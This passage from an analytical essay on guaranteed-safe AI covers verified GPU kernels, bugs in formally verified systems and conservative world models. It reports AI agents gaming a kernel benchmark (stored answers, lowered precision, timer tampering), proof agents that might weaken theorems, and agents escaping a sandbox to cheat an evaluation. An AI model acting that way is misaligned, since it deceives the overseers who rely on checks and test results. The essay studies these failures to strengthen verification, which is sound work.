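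The agents write the proofs, but the theorem comes from the task. A confused or dishonest agent can therefore waste time, but it cannot get a certificate by proving something easier. To illustrate what step 3 adds, Zhang and colleagues use a kernel of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier. The kernel may pass every test, because the threads may happen to finish in the right order on a given GPU. But the proof fails, and the failure identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

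### What people still have to trust

As with older verified software, the theorem is only as good as its trust boundary. Zhang and colleagues attach the list to every certificate:

- The model of the GPU matches the real one, apart from its stated simplifications. The largest of these is that arithmetic is exact.
- Threads without data races give the same result in every order. The team relies on published theory for this and has not proved it in Lean.
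- The Lean version of the reference program matches the original. An agent writes this version, and the team tests it on random inputs.
- The task correctly describes the kernel's inputs, outputs and launch settings, and the surrounding software respects that description.
- Lean is sound, and so are a few smaller components, such as the program that converts the translation back into text.

Almost none of this changes from one kernel to the next, so people can review it once and then accept any number of certificates.

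The model leaves out memory limits, so a kernel can satisfy the theorem and still write outside the space it was given. Vu and Tan found six bugs of this kind in production software. Such a kernel can do real damage if it overwrites another program's data.

### What LARK has proved

The language model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 simple kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language, 10 of 12 in HIP, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, and nine of 12 in CUDA. The stronger model Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels, which combine several operations into one program, while GLM 5.3 proved only one. Two weaker models proved three of the 12 simple kernels in each language. Every failure came from running out of attempts or money, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a kernel is incorrect. With GLM 5.3, each successful proof of a simple kernel in PTX or CUDA cost about $73, including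 failed attempts.

To see whether LARK would accept faulty kernels, the team made one harmful change at a time to verified kernels. LARK rejected all 42 versions. The changes affected arithmetic, memory addresses, barriers, registers and loop limits, all of which the theorem covers. None of the changes lowered the precision or interfered with the timer, so the experiment does not test the exploits that Lin and colleagues found most often.

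The team also tried ten kernels from widely used software, and LARK verified nine. Each kernel first had to be rewritten in a form that LARK accepts. For eight of the nine, this changed what the kernel does, for instance by reading 64-bit positions as 32-bit ones or by leaving out the step that unpacks compressed numbers. The certificates cover the rewritten kernels, not the ones users run.

LARK rejected the tenth kernel because of a data race. One thread could read a memory cell while another was writing to it, but the kernel never used the value it read, so the race was harmless and comparing outputs could not have revealed it. LARK forbids all races because deciding which ones matter would require a more complicated proof. Removing this one took only a one-line change, and Opus 5.5 then proved the kernel correct.

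Verified kernels can also be fast. The PTX versions beat the best kernel from the established libraries on 11 of the 14 tasks that had one. But LARK's model leaves out some of the newest hardware features. NVIDIA's kernel for one kind of matrix multiplication uses those features, and the verified PTX kernel took 1.3 times as long.

In the main experiments, the team fixed each kernel before any agent tried to verify it, so no search optimised the kernels to pass LARK. The results show that language models can now write proofs about realistic low-level code, but not what would happen if an AI system searched for the fastest kernel that LARK would accept.

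### Exact arithmetic and rounding

The exact arithmetic is probably the best opportunity for such a search. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, which is enough to represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only the even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096.

Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones in sequence and keeps the running total in this format. The total rises correctly to 2,048. The next sum is 2,049, which lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, and that is 2,048:

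$$2{,}048 + 1 = 2{,}049 \;\longrightarrow\; 2{,}048.$$

The same thing happens at each of the remaining 2,047 additions, so the kernel returns 2,048. In LARK's model the total after $j$ additions is exactly $j$, so the result is 4,096 and the theorem is true. A second kernel could add the ones in 64 groups of 64 and then add the group totals. It would return 4,096 on a real GPU, because every total along the way fits into 16 bits. Both kernels satisfy the same theorem, although the first loses half the sum on a real GPU.

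A test with random inputs could miss the difference. If the 4,096 numbers have a typical size of 1 and are negative as often as positive, the running total usually stays within 200 of zero. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers in that range are at most an eighth apart, so the final error is usually below 2, which a tolerance suited to 16-bit arithmetic may allow.

Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover rounding or overflow, and they leave numerical accuracy to a separate test on the GPU. They do not discuss a kernel that deliberately computes in 16 bits when the task requires 32, but their definitions suggest that it could get a certificate. Each number in the model has a format label and an exact value. Because the model does not round, converting a number from 32 to 16 bits changes its label but not its value. In a case disclosed in the appendices, LARK accepts a reduced-precision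 mode of NVIDIA's matrix instruction as if it were full 32-bit arithmetic. It refuses some other low-precision formats, including all 8-bit numbers.

The most common exploit in the NVIDIA count therefore appears to fall outside LARK's guarantee, leaving only the numerical test to catch it. The team did not try such a kernel, so this is an inference.

Leaving out rounding is reasonable because most optimisations change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding slightly. A verifier that demanded identical results would reject nearly every fast kernel. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic accepts these harmless changes, but it also accepts changes that cause harmful rounding errors. Engineers want a proof that the real output differs from the reference by no more than a stated amount, which LARK does not provide. Its theorem holds for every order in which the threads can run,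 but because its model omits rounding, a real GPU may produce a result that the model does not allow.

### Which exploits a proof rules out

The table sorts the main exploits by whether LARK's theorem excludes them. The counts come from Lin and colleagues. The second row describes kernels from the Sakana follow-up, for which there is no comparable count.

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Excluded by the theorem? |
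|---|---|---|
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | Yes, if the certified kernel is what actually runs |
| Giving fixed answers for the test inputs | Not counted | Yes, for every input of the stated size |
| Computing at lower precision | 259 | Apparently not, because the model ignores rounding |
| Altering the timing functions | 134 | No, because the theorem does not mention time |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | No, for the same reason |

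The last three rows account for 493 of the 589 rejected submissions (84%), so a proof of correctness would not have prevented most of the gaming in this benchmark.

That figure needs careful interpretation. The two timing exploits target the timer rather than the correctness check, so a proof of correctness should not be expected to stop them. Ordinary security measures can help, such as running the timer where the submitted code cannot reach it. Lowered precision is a more serious problem for the approach because it changes the answers, whose correctness the certificate is supposed to guarantee.

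The condition in the first row also matters in practice, because some agents stored answers in the Python code around a kernel. LARK proves a theorem about the kernel alone, so the surrounding code could still return a stored answer without running the kernel.

### Volta and Kernel Contracts

Volta, an older tool than LARK, compares two kernels without asking a language model for a proof. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built it to run both on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula, and then to check whether the formulas are equal. For example, a common operation called softmax turns two numbers into shares that add up to 1. The plain version and a version that avoids very large numbers give

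$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{x_1 - M}}{e^{x_1 - M} + e^{x_2 - M}}, \qquad M = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by $e^{M}$ gives the first, so the two kernels agree for all inputs. Volta checked the formulas for every kernel in its evaluation in under three minutes.

This speed comes with more assumptions. The reference must be a GPU kernel, so any error in it becomes part of the specification. The sizes of all tables must be fixed in advance. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It ignores changes of number format, so lowered precision would pass here too.

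Volta found a model gap that had developed over time. It rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because of data races. Their author had relied on small groups of threads running in lockstep, which NVIDIA later stopped supporting. The kernels could have passed every test on the hardware of the time.

When Vu and Tan ran Volta on their 82 bugs, it detected nine. Their own tool, RACER, also compares formulas, but it covers all thread blocks and more kinds of instruction. The comparison favours RACER because the 82 bugs are the ones RACER had found. Like Volta, RACER uses exact arithmetic, so it can catch the wrong sign in the variance formula but not a loss of precision.

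Kernel Contracts addresses what a kernel should compute. Veit points out that engineers can truthfully call programs "FP8 kernels", meaning that they use 8-bit numbers, even when their results disagree from the second decimal place on. The label doesn't specify how precisely a kernel keeps its running totals or when it may switch to another format. A contract would state both in writing. Its eight parts include the allowed inputs, the reference, the tolerance, the method of measurement and the pattern that reveals a violation.

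One type of contract requires a kernel to keep every intermediate total at the declared precision. If the contract declared 32-bit totals, the kernel that stops at 2,048 would break it. The test for this contract uses inputs large enough to exceed the range of a lower-precision format, which exposes a kernel that keeps its totals in that format. Veit also requires an example of a bad kernel for each contract, one that passes basic tests but violates the contract. If the contract's test can't distinguish the bad kernel from a good one, the test is too weak.

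Contracts could cover what exact arithmetic leaves out, but they rely on measurement, so a violation can still go undetected on an input that nobody measured. Veit describes the Sakana case as an under-specified contract. That makes it a specification gap, since the test never required the kernels to work on sizes outside the benchmark.

Another option is to check each result as the hardware produces it. Suppose a GPU returns $C$ as the product of two large tables $A$ and $B$. A checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. On an NVIDIA H100, ten such checks added 0.48% overhead to the largest multiplication that Veit measured. This method checks the rounded numbers that the GPU returned, but it also needs a tolerance. In the experiments, it caught every error 1.5 times as large as its threshold and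 none of those half as large.

### A complete specification, written in advance

GPU kernels are an unusually easy case for guaranteed-safe AI because the specification already exists. Vu and Tan note that a few dozen operations account for nearly all the computation in a large language model, and each has a precise mathematical meaning. The slow reference program gives the right answer for every input, so any difference from it counts as a failure, and nobody has to think of all the ways a kernel could go wrong.

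The world model is also easier to build than most. People designed the GPU, its makers publish what each instruction does, and researchers can run an instruction as often as they like to check their description of it. The model doesn't need to include weather, markets or human behaviour. If the verifier rejects a kernel, the slow program can still do the job, so caution only uses more time and electricity.

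An AI system that manages a power grid has no such reference, because no slower program already makes the right decision in every situation. People would have to write down which outcomes are unacceptable.

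## Failures in formally verified engineering systems

Since the 2000s, engineers have also written specifications for software that has no reference program, and proved that the code meets them. People wrote nearly all of these programs, and they wanted working software rather than the highest score a checker would allow, so most of the programs' failures are ordinary bugs rather than proxy gaming.

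### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers so that it keeps running when one of them crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, and tested the servers with duplicated, reordered and lost network packets, failed disk writes and sudden crashes. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on a common state.

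They found no protocol bugs, but they did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Location | Bugs | Main kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Model gap |
| Specifications | 2 | Specification gap |
| Verification tools | 3 | Checking gap |

The connecting code often failed to behave as the proofs assumed. Verdi's server treated a single read from the network as a whole request, and crashed when the read returned only part of one. It also deleted its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang.

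Fonseca and colleagues include one bug in this group although it occurred in code generated from the verified part. A function built a list of missing entries by calling itself once for each entry. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory set aside for them and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. Neither the proof nor LARK's model of the GPU accounts for running out of memory.

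The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's prover and read its output. If the prover crashed, the output still began with a normal summary, and the program stopped reading there and reported success. It would then accept anything, including code that asserted a falsehood. The IronFleet package did cause such crashes, because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries.

IronFleet's specification also did not require servers to filter out duplicate messages. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that receives the same "add 1 to the counter" message twice should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did filter out duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that linearizability, the property they had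 set out to prove, did not include this requirement as they understood it. They added a comment to the code to say so.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes while the others had many more features and users. But the proofs covered the protocols, and in eight months of looking they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems.

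### CompCert and ordinary compilers

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can produce a faulty program from correct source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and looked for any whose result differed from the majority.

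"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 for LLVM and 79 for GCC, the two main open-source ones. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six mistranslations that came from the front end, the stage that first interprets the C code. The proof did not cover that stage. In one case, the program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the code CompCert produced evaluated the comparison as false.

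Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in the field. The developers had assumed the assembler, which runs next, would reject such a number, and it did.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but found none in CompCert's middle stages. The search took about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic or text strings, so the result is little evidence of how well CompCert handles them. CompCert's main developer responded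 to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of that stage, which is a better repair than correcting the six bugs individually.

### What seL4 assumes about the hardware

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that runs beneath all the others on a computer and controls which memory each of them may use. Its first proof, published in 2009, assumed that the compiler was correct. The proof now reaches the binary code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted space.

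The developers publish their trust boundary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the research group's own account include these assumptions:

- About 600 lines of assembly code, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which keep copies of recently used data.
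- The hardware works as advertised, and nobody has tampered with it.

In 2013 the group proved that seL4 can stop information from passing between programs that a security policy keeps apart. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that presented the result, noted that the proof did not cover timing channels. Programs that share a cache compete for space in it, so one program can sometimes infer what another is doing by timing its own memory accesses. The proof also required the user to disable direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor.

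Attackers can exploit these assumptions without finding a mistake in the kernel. In 2014 researchers described Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Those bits could be in memory that seL4 had correctly barred the program from accessing. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, which worked on many Intel processors. When a program tried to read forbidden memory, the processor briefly carried out the operation before cancelling it, which left traces in the cache. The program could then recover the forbidden data by timing its own memory accesses, even if the kernel had followed its specification.

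Hardware makers and kernel developers have added defences against both attacks, and tamper-evident hardware can help against physical interference. But assuming that hardware works as advertised still means relying on a huge amount of engineering that seL4's developers don't control and can't inspect.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

Developers used an optimiser for much of the design of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. The optimiser then calculated the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a large table.

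In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice is safe in which positions. They counted advice as safe if the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They then compared their theorem with the system's table and found situations in which the system gave advice that the theorem did not allow.

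Some of these conflicts were less serious than they sound. ACAS X updates its advice every second, so a later instruction can often correct an earlier one, and an optimiser that weighs collisions against false alarms will accept some risk. Even so, the proof gave the developers specific cases to examine from outside the model their optimiser had used. The theorem was an independent check because nobody had optimised the table to satisfy it.

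The theorem also has a model gap, because it assumes that both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a given acceleration. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 20 seconds from crossing, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft will be about 460 feet apart when their paths cross if the other one flies level, but they will have no separation if the other pilot begins an identical climb at the same moment.

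### Requirements errors in spacecraft

Errors also gather in specifications and interfaces in software without formal proofs, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise only because verification removes other errors. Robyn Lutz traced the causes of 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993). The potentially hazardous ones came mostly from written requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Coding slips confined to a single module were rare.

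The errors in this study had survived until engineers tested the assembled system. Earlier tests of individual modules had presumably caught many coding slips, so the pattern holds for the errors that remained but not for all the mistakes programmers made.

### The Signal verification

All of these proofs took experts a great deal of work, but AI is now reducing that work. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that it had verified core parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other apps so that only the sender and recipient can read them. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs in Lean.

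The specifications cover how two people set up a shared secret and how their devices keep changing the keys during a conversation. They require that messages stay confidential, that each person is talking to the intended person, and that a stolen key exposes only a limited part of the conversation. The team proved these properties for the compiled version of libsignal, the library that Signal's apps use, so a compiler bug like those Csmith found could not invalidate the result.

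Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof has about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and another 5.3 million connecting it to the individual machine instructions. Lean checks all of these, but Libnanews' *Signal* reports that people still have to trust some 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe the machine. That is only 0.4% of the total, but about three times the length of seL4's C code in 2013, and reviewers can miss things in a text that long.

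The proof doesn't cover the apps or the phones they run on. It also assumes the lowest layer of cryptography works, representing it by statements of what each component should do. As Tom's Hardware points out, someone could probably add code to the app that copies messages after decryption without violating anything in the proof.

Components outside a proof can have serious flaws even when specialists write them. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) accused CE Labs, a formal-verification firm, of playing down vulnerabilities in its cryptographic libraries. The two most severe were in hpke-rs, which part of Signal's code depends on. One was the reuse of a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. The other could expose past messages if keys were later stolen. This is one side's account of a dispute, and it is not evidence against the proof that DeepMind announced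 nine months later.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. Signal was a favourable case, though, because earlier formal analysis had already led to improvements in the protocol for setting up the shared secret, as Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes.

The team also tested its specifications by reintroducing two long-fixed bugs into a copy of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, summarising a report by Ars Technica, says that the system could not verify the buggy code. ETV Bharat reports the stronger result that the system proved both faulty versions insecure. The specifications were therefore strong enough to exclude these two bugs. They may be weaker against undiscovered flaws, because experts who know a protocol's history can write specifications with its past failures in mind.

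The researchers say that most of their effort went into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Simple properties are easier to prove for many programs at once. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries never crash, given certain assumptions and limits on the input. This guarantee is useful for libraries that people wrote to do a job, but it would be almost worthless as a target for an optimiser, because a function that does nothing also satisfies it.

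### From accidental failures to deliberate search

Fonseca and colleagues explain why verified components did so well. Such a component can violate a property only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a flaw that hides that same mistake. Suppose programmers get some feature wrong with probability $p$, and the specification fails to require it with probability $q$. If the two are independent,

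$$\Pr(\text{failure by accident}) = pq .$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 1%, the probability of failure is one in 10,000. Now suppose an optimiser writes the code and scores higher if it leaves the feature out. A strong enough optimiser will leave it out whenever the specification allows, so the probability of failure rises to $q$, or one in 100.

The accident record then understates the risk by a factor of $1/p$, which is larger when the programmers were more careful. The factor is smaller if the same misunderstanding tends to affect both the code and the specification, because accidents are then more common than $pq$. The understatement also disappears for features that take no extra effort or resources to include.

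IronFleet's specification did not require the server to filter duplicate messages, but its programmers had written the filter anyway, so the gap did no harm. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that made random changes to functions they chose, and ran the verifier on the results. Depending on the function, the tool needed 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts on average to produce a server that no longer filtered duplicates and still passed. The researchers knew which functions to change, which made this easier. But the tool made its changes at random, and an AI agent that understands the program would need far fewer attempts. Skipping the filter would also save the server some work, so a search for the fastest verified server could well make the same change.

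CompCert did withstand a deliberate search, but Csmith was searching for inputs that would make a finished compiler fail, and the proof already covered every input to the verified stages. An optimiser in guaranteed-safe AI would instead search for new designs. Each design would have its own valid proof, and each could benefit from something the specification left out. Six years of processor time spent testing inputs is therefore strong evidence for CompCert's proof, but little evidence of how well a specification would hold up against a search over compilers.

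The locations of the bugs probably carry over better than their frequency, because a sound proof excludes the same failures no matter who or what wrote the code. But the locations may also change. Fonseca and colleagues found critical bugs only in the tools around the provers' core reasoning, while OpenAI's AI systems found soundness flaws in Lean's core.

AI agents that write proofs can also produce a file that compiles but doesn't prove the intended theorem. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes agents that prove that real-time software meets its deadlines, warns that an agent might quietly change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproven axiom. The system therefore confines the agents to a sandbox, and a separate process checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof proves it.

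That protection depends on the sandbox, which proofs about the design don't cover. Krentsel and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production systems to try to cheat the evaluation. None of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems involved anything like this, because those programs did not have the goal of passing their checks.

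The attacks on hardware may be a better guide than the bug counts, since researchers found them by trying to break the assumptions. The flaw behind Meltdown had been in processors for years before anyone published it, and a record of accidental crashes would not have revealed it.

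## Guarantees designed to tolerate modelling errors

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI don't expect their models of the world to be exact. By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err towards allowing for too many possible outcomes. They and others have proposed further safeguards, including backup controllers and chips that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. Most of these safeguards address the model gap, and only a few help with the specification gap.

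### A safety margin for braking

A conservative over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Let $R$ be the set of real behaviours, $M$ the set that the model allows, and $\varphi$ the specification. The reasoning is short:

$$R \subseteq M \ \text{ and } \ \varphi(b) \text{ for every } b \in M \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varphi(b) \text{ for every } b \in R.$$

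Nobody has to know which behaviour will occur, or how likely it is.

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its specification says that it must never hit a stationary obstacle ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The braking rate depends on the tyres, the load and the road. The engineers can't predict it exactly, but they are confident that it lies between 4 and 8 m/s². The car therefore needs between 25 and 50 metres to stop, and a conservative guarantee requires 50 metres of clear road ahead at this speed.

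This covers any error within the range. If the engineers expected 7 m/s² and the brakes deliver 4.5, the car still stops in time. However, it reduces performance. On a good road, the car keeps twice the distance it needs. On a bend with only 30 metres of visibility, it has to slow to 15.5 m/s, although 21.9 m/s would be safe with the best braking.

Then the car reaches a patch of ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s².

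| Braking rate | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 50 m of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Already stopped |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 0 |
| 3.9 m/s² | 51.3 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 17.3 m/s |

The proof is still valid, but the guarantee does not apply because the icy road is outside $M$, and the car hits the obstacle at 87% of its original speed. If the engineers widened the range to include ice, the car would have to keep 200 metres clear on every road, wet or dry, or drive at 10 m/s wherever it can see only 50 metres.

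Optimisation makes braking rates just outside the range more dangerous. A careful human driver often leaves more room than she needs, but a search for the fastest controller that passes the proof will tend to select one that leaves only 50 metres. A braking rate of 3.9 m/s², barely outside the range, would then cause a collision.

The margin doesn't protect against a harm that the specification omits. The fastest certified controller might approach a queue of traffic at full speed and brake as hard as it can once the gap is down to 50 metres. Its car never hits the one in front, but the driver behind may run into it. The engineers could add more braking rates to $M$, but the verifier would still check only for obstacles ahead.

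Engineers already use over-approximation successfully. The proof about the collision-avoidance system ACAS X covers any pull-up stronger than a stated minimum, and LARK's theorem covers every order in which a GPU's threads can run. But the ACAS X proof fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and LARK's theorem fixed the rounding of numbers, both of which vary in reality, so the margins protected only against the variations that somebody had decided to include.

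### People as a set of possible behaviours

Many AI systems affect people, who are much harder to model than brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to establish safety for all of them. A system can combine this loose model of people with a much tighter model of its own sensors.

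For example, a pedestrian stands two metres from the car's path and might walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, so she could be in front of the car in one second. The car must be able either to stop before it reaches her or to pass her within that second. If it reacts instantly, brakes at 4 m/s² and has negligible length, it can always do one or the other when

$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} \le v \times 1, \quad\text{so}\quad v \le 8 \text{ m/s}.$$

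That is about 29 km/h, and nobody has to predict whether she will step out. But if the model also includes her running at 4 m/s, the car's speed limit falls to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h), and the car must drive that slowly past everyone who stands near the kerb. Leaving out running would keep traffic moving but create a model gap.

This approach has a clear advantage over testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a record of a million safe miles may stop being a good guide if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. A set that already includes aggressive driving covers that change. But the approach works best where physics limits what people can do. No similar limit is known for how a person might react to a message, which is why commenters on Ammann's essay worried about modelling human psychology.

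### Several world models at once

Engineers may also be unsure which model is right. They can then keep several and either require an action to be safe in all of them or weight the models by how well they fit the data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, has worked on the weighting approach. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. The committee is safe if it always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate, but then a single member with an implausible theory can block any action.

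Their compromise is to consider only theories that remain plausible. They rank the theories by their probability given the data, and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest that any of the remaining theories predicts.

Suppose a car is considering whether to overtake, and it has three theories about the road:

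| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 25% | 2% |
| Icy | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average risk is 2.6%. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ excludes the icy theory and gives an estimate of 2%, below the average. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ includes the theory and gives an estimate of 40%.

The guarantee requires a small $\alpha$. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data arrive. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

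$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*),$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory never leaves the set, so the estimate is never below the real risk. With more theories to consider, each one usually starts with a lower probability, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller.

The method was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 ways to assign values to the arms' features, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the method performed about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward.

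The estimates exceeded the real risk more often than the theorem guarantees, so in practice a larger $\alpha$ may be acceptable. But with a large $\alpha$, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The true theory was also always among the 1,024 candidates. Changing $\alpha$ cannot supply a theory that includes ice if nobody has one.

The method can help with some specification gaps, because theories can differ on what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider an AI system that could tamper with the equipment that records harm. One theory defines harm as actual damage, and another defines it as whatever the equipment records as damage. While the equipment works, both theories fit the data equally well, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both very probably stay in the set. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail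 can block the first attempt, but this depends on somebody having included such a theory. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem a form of proxy gaming in which an agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the estimator wrongly rates as low.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses the risk estimator's own motives. It proposes training a neural network to predict without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The paper shows that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. It argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them for a real system.

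Their guarantee is relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the data, and they leave open whether the data would reveal the relevant hazards. They also exclude adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that searches for a harmful action the predictor rates as safe.

### Specifications for the whole system

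Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for a whole system rather than for each part, which can narrow the specification gap. For example, a self-driving car's camera might score 99% on a recognition test and still miss pedestrians in dark clothes. A rule about the car's distance from people is closer to what the engineers want.

The camera's errors still matter, but they now belong in the world model. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million times. But if fog blinds both once in 10,000 times, joint failures are about 100 times as common. Moving the difficulty from the specification to the model is usually an improvement, because engineers can measure how often sensors fail together and add a margin, whereas measuring the sensors would not reveal a forgotten requirement.

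### Monitors and fallback controllers

A guarantee can also include a plan for when its assumptions fail. In an example by Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car has to follow a rulebook in a stated set of scenarios. Some rules can outrank others, so avoiding a person could take priority over staying in lane. The world model describes the car's other components, the road, the weather, the time of day and the people nearby. Runtime monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, because switching off the car's controller at speed would be dangerous. The backup has to meet only a smaller, core specification, and its proof relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

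For the car on ice, everything depends on when the monitor notices:

- If it notices when the wheels slip 50 metres from an obstacle, the backup can't prevent the crash, because it has the same tyres as the main controller.
- If it notices on the ice with no obstacle in sight, the backup can slow the car to 10 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 50 metres. Slowing down takes 150 metres and ten seconds, during which the car has no guarantee.
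- If it recognises the ice in advance, for instance from a warning sent by another car, the backup can slow down on the dry road. This takes at most 37.5 metres, so the warning has to come at least that far before the ice begins.

A monitor that caught nine in ten modelling errors in time would raise the chance of staying safe through a hundred periods, each with a 1% risk, from 37% to 90%. It would require extra sensors and a second controller that needs its own proof, and its false alarms would slow the car for no reason. The system also needs a safe state to retreat to. A car can usually pull over, but a power grid has to keep running while engineers correct their model.

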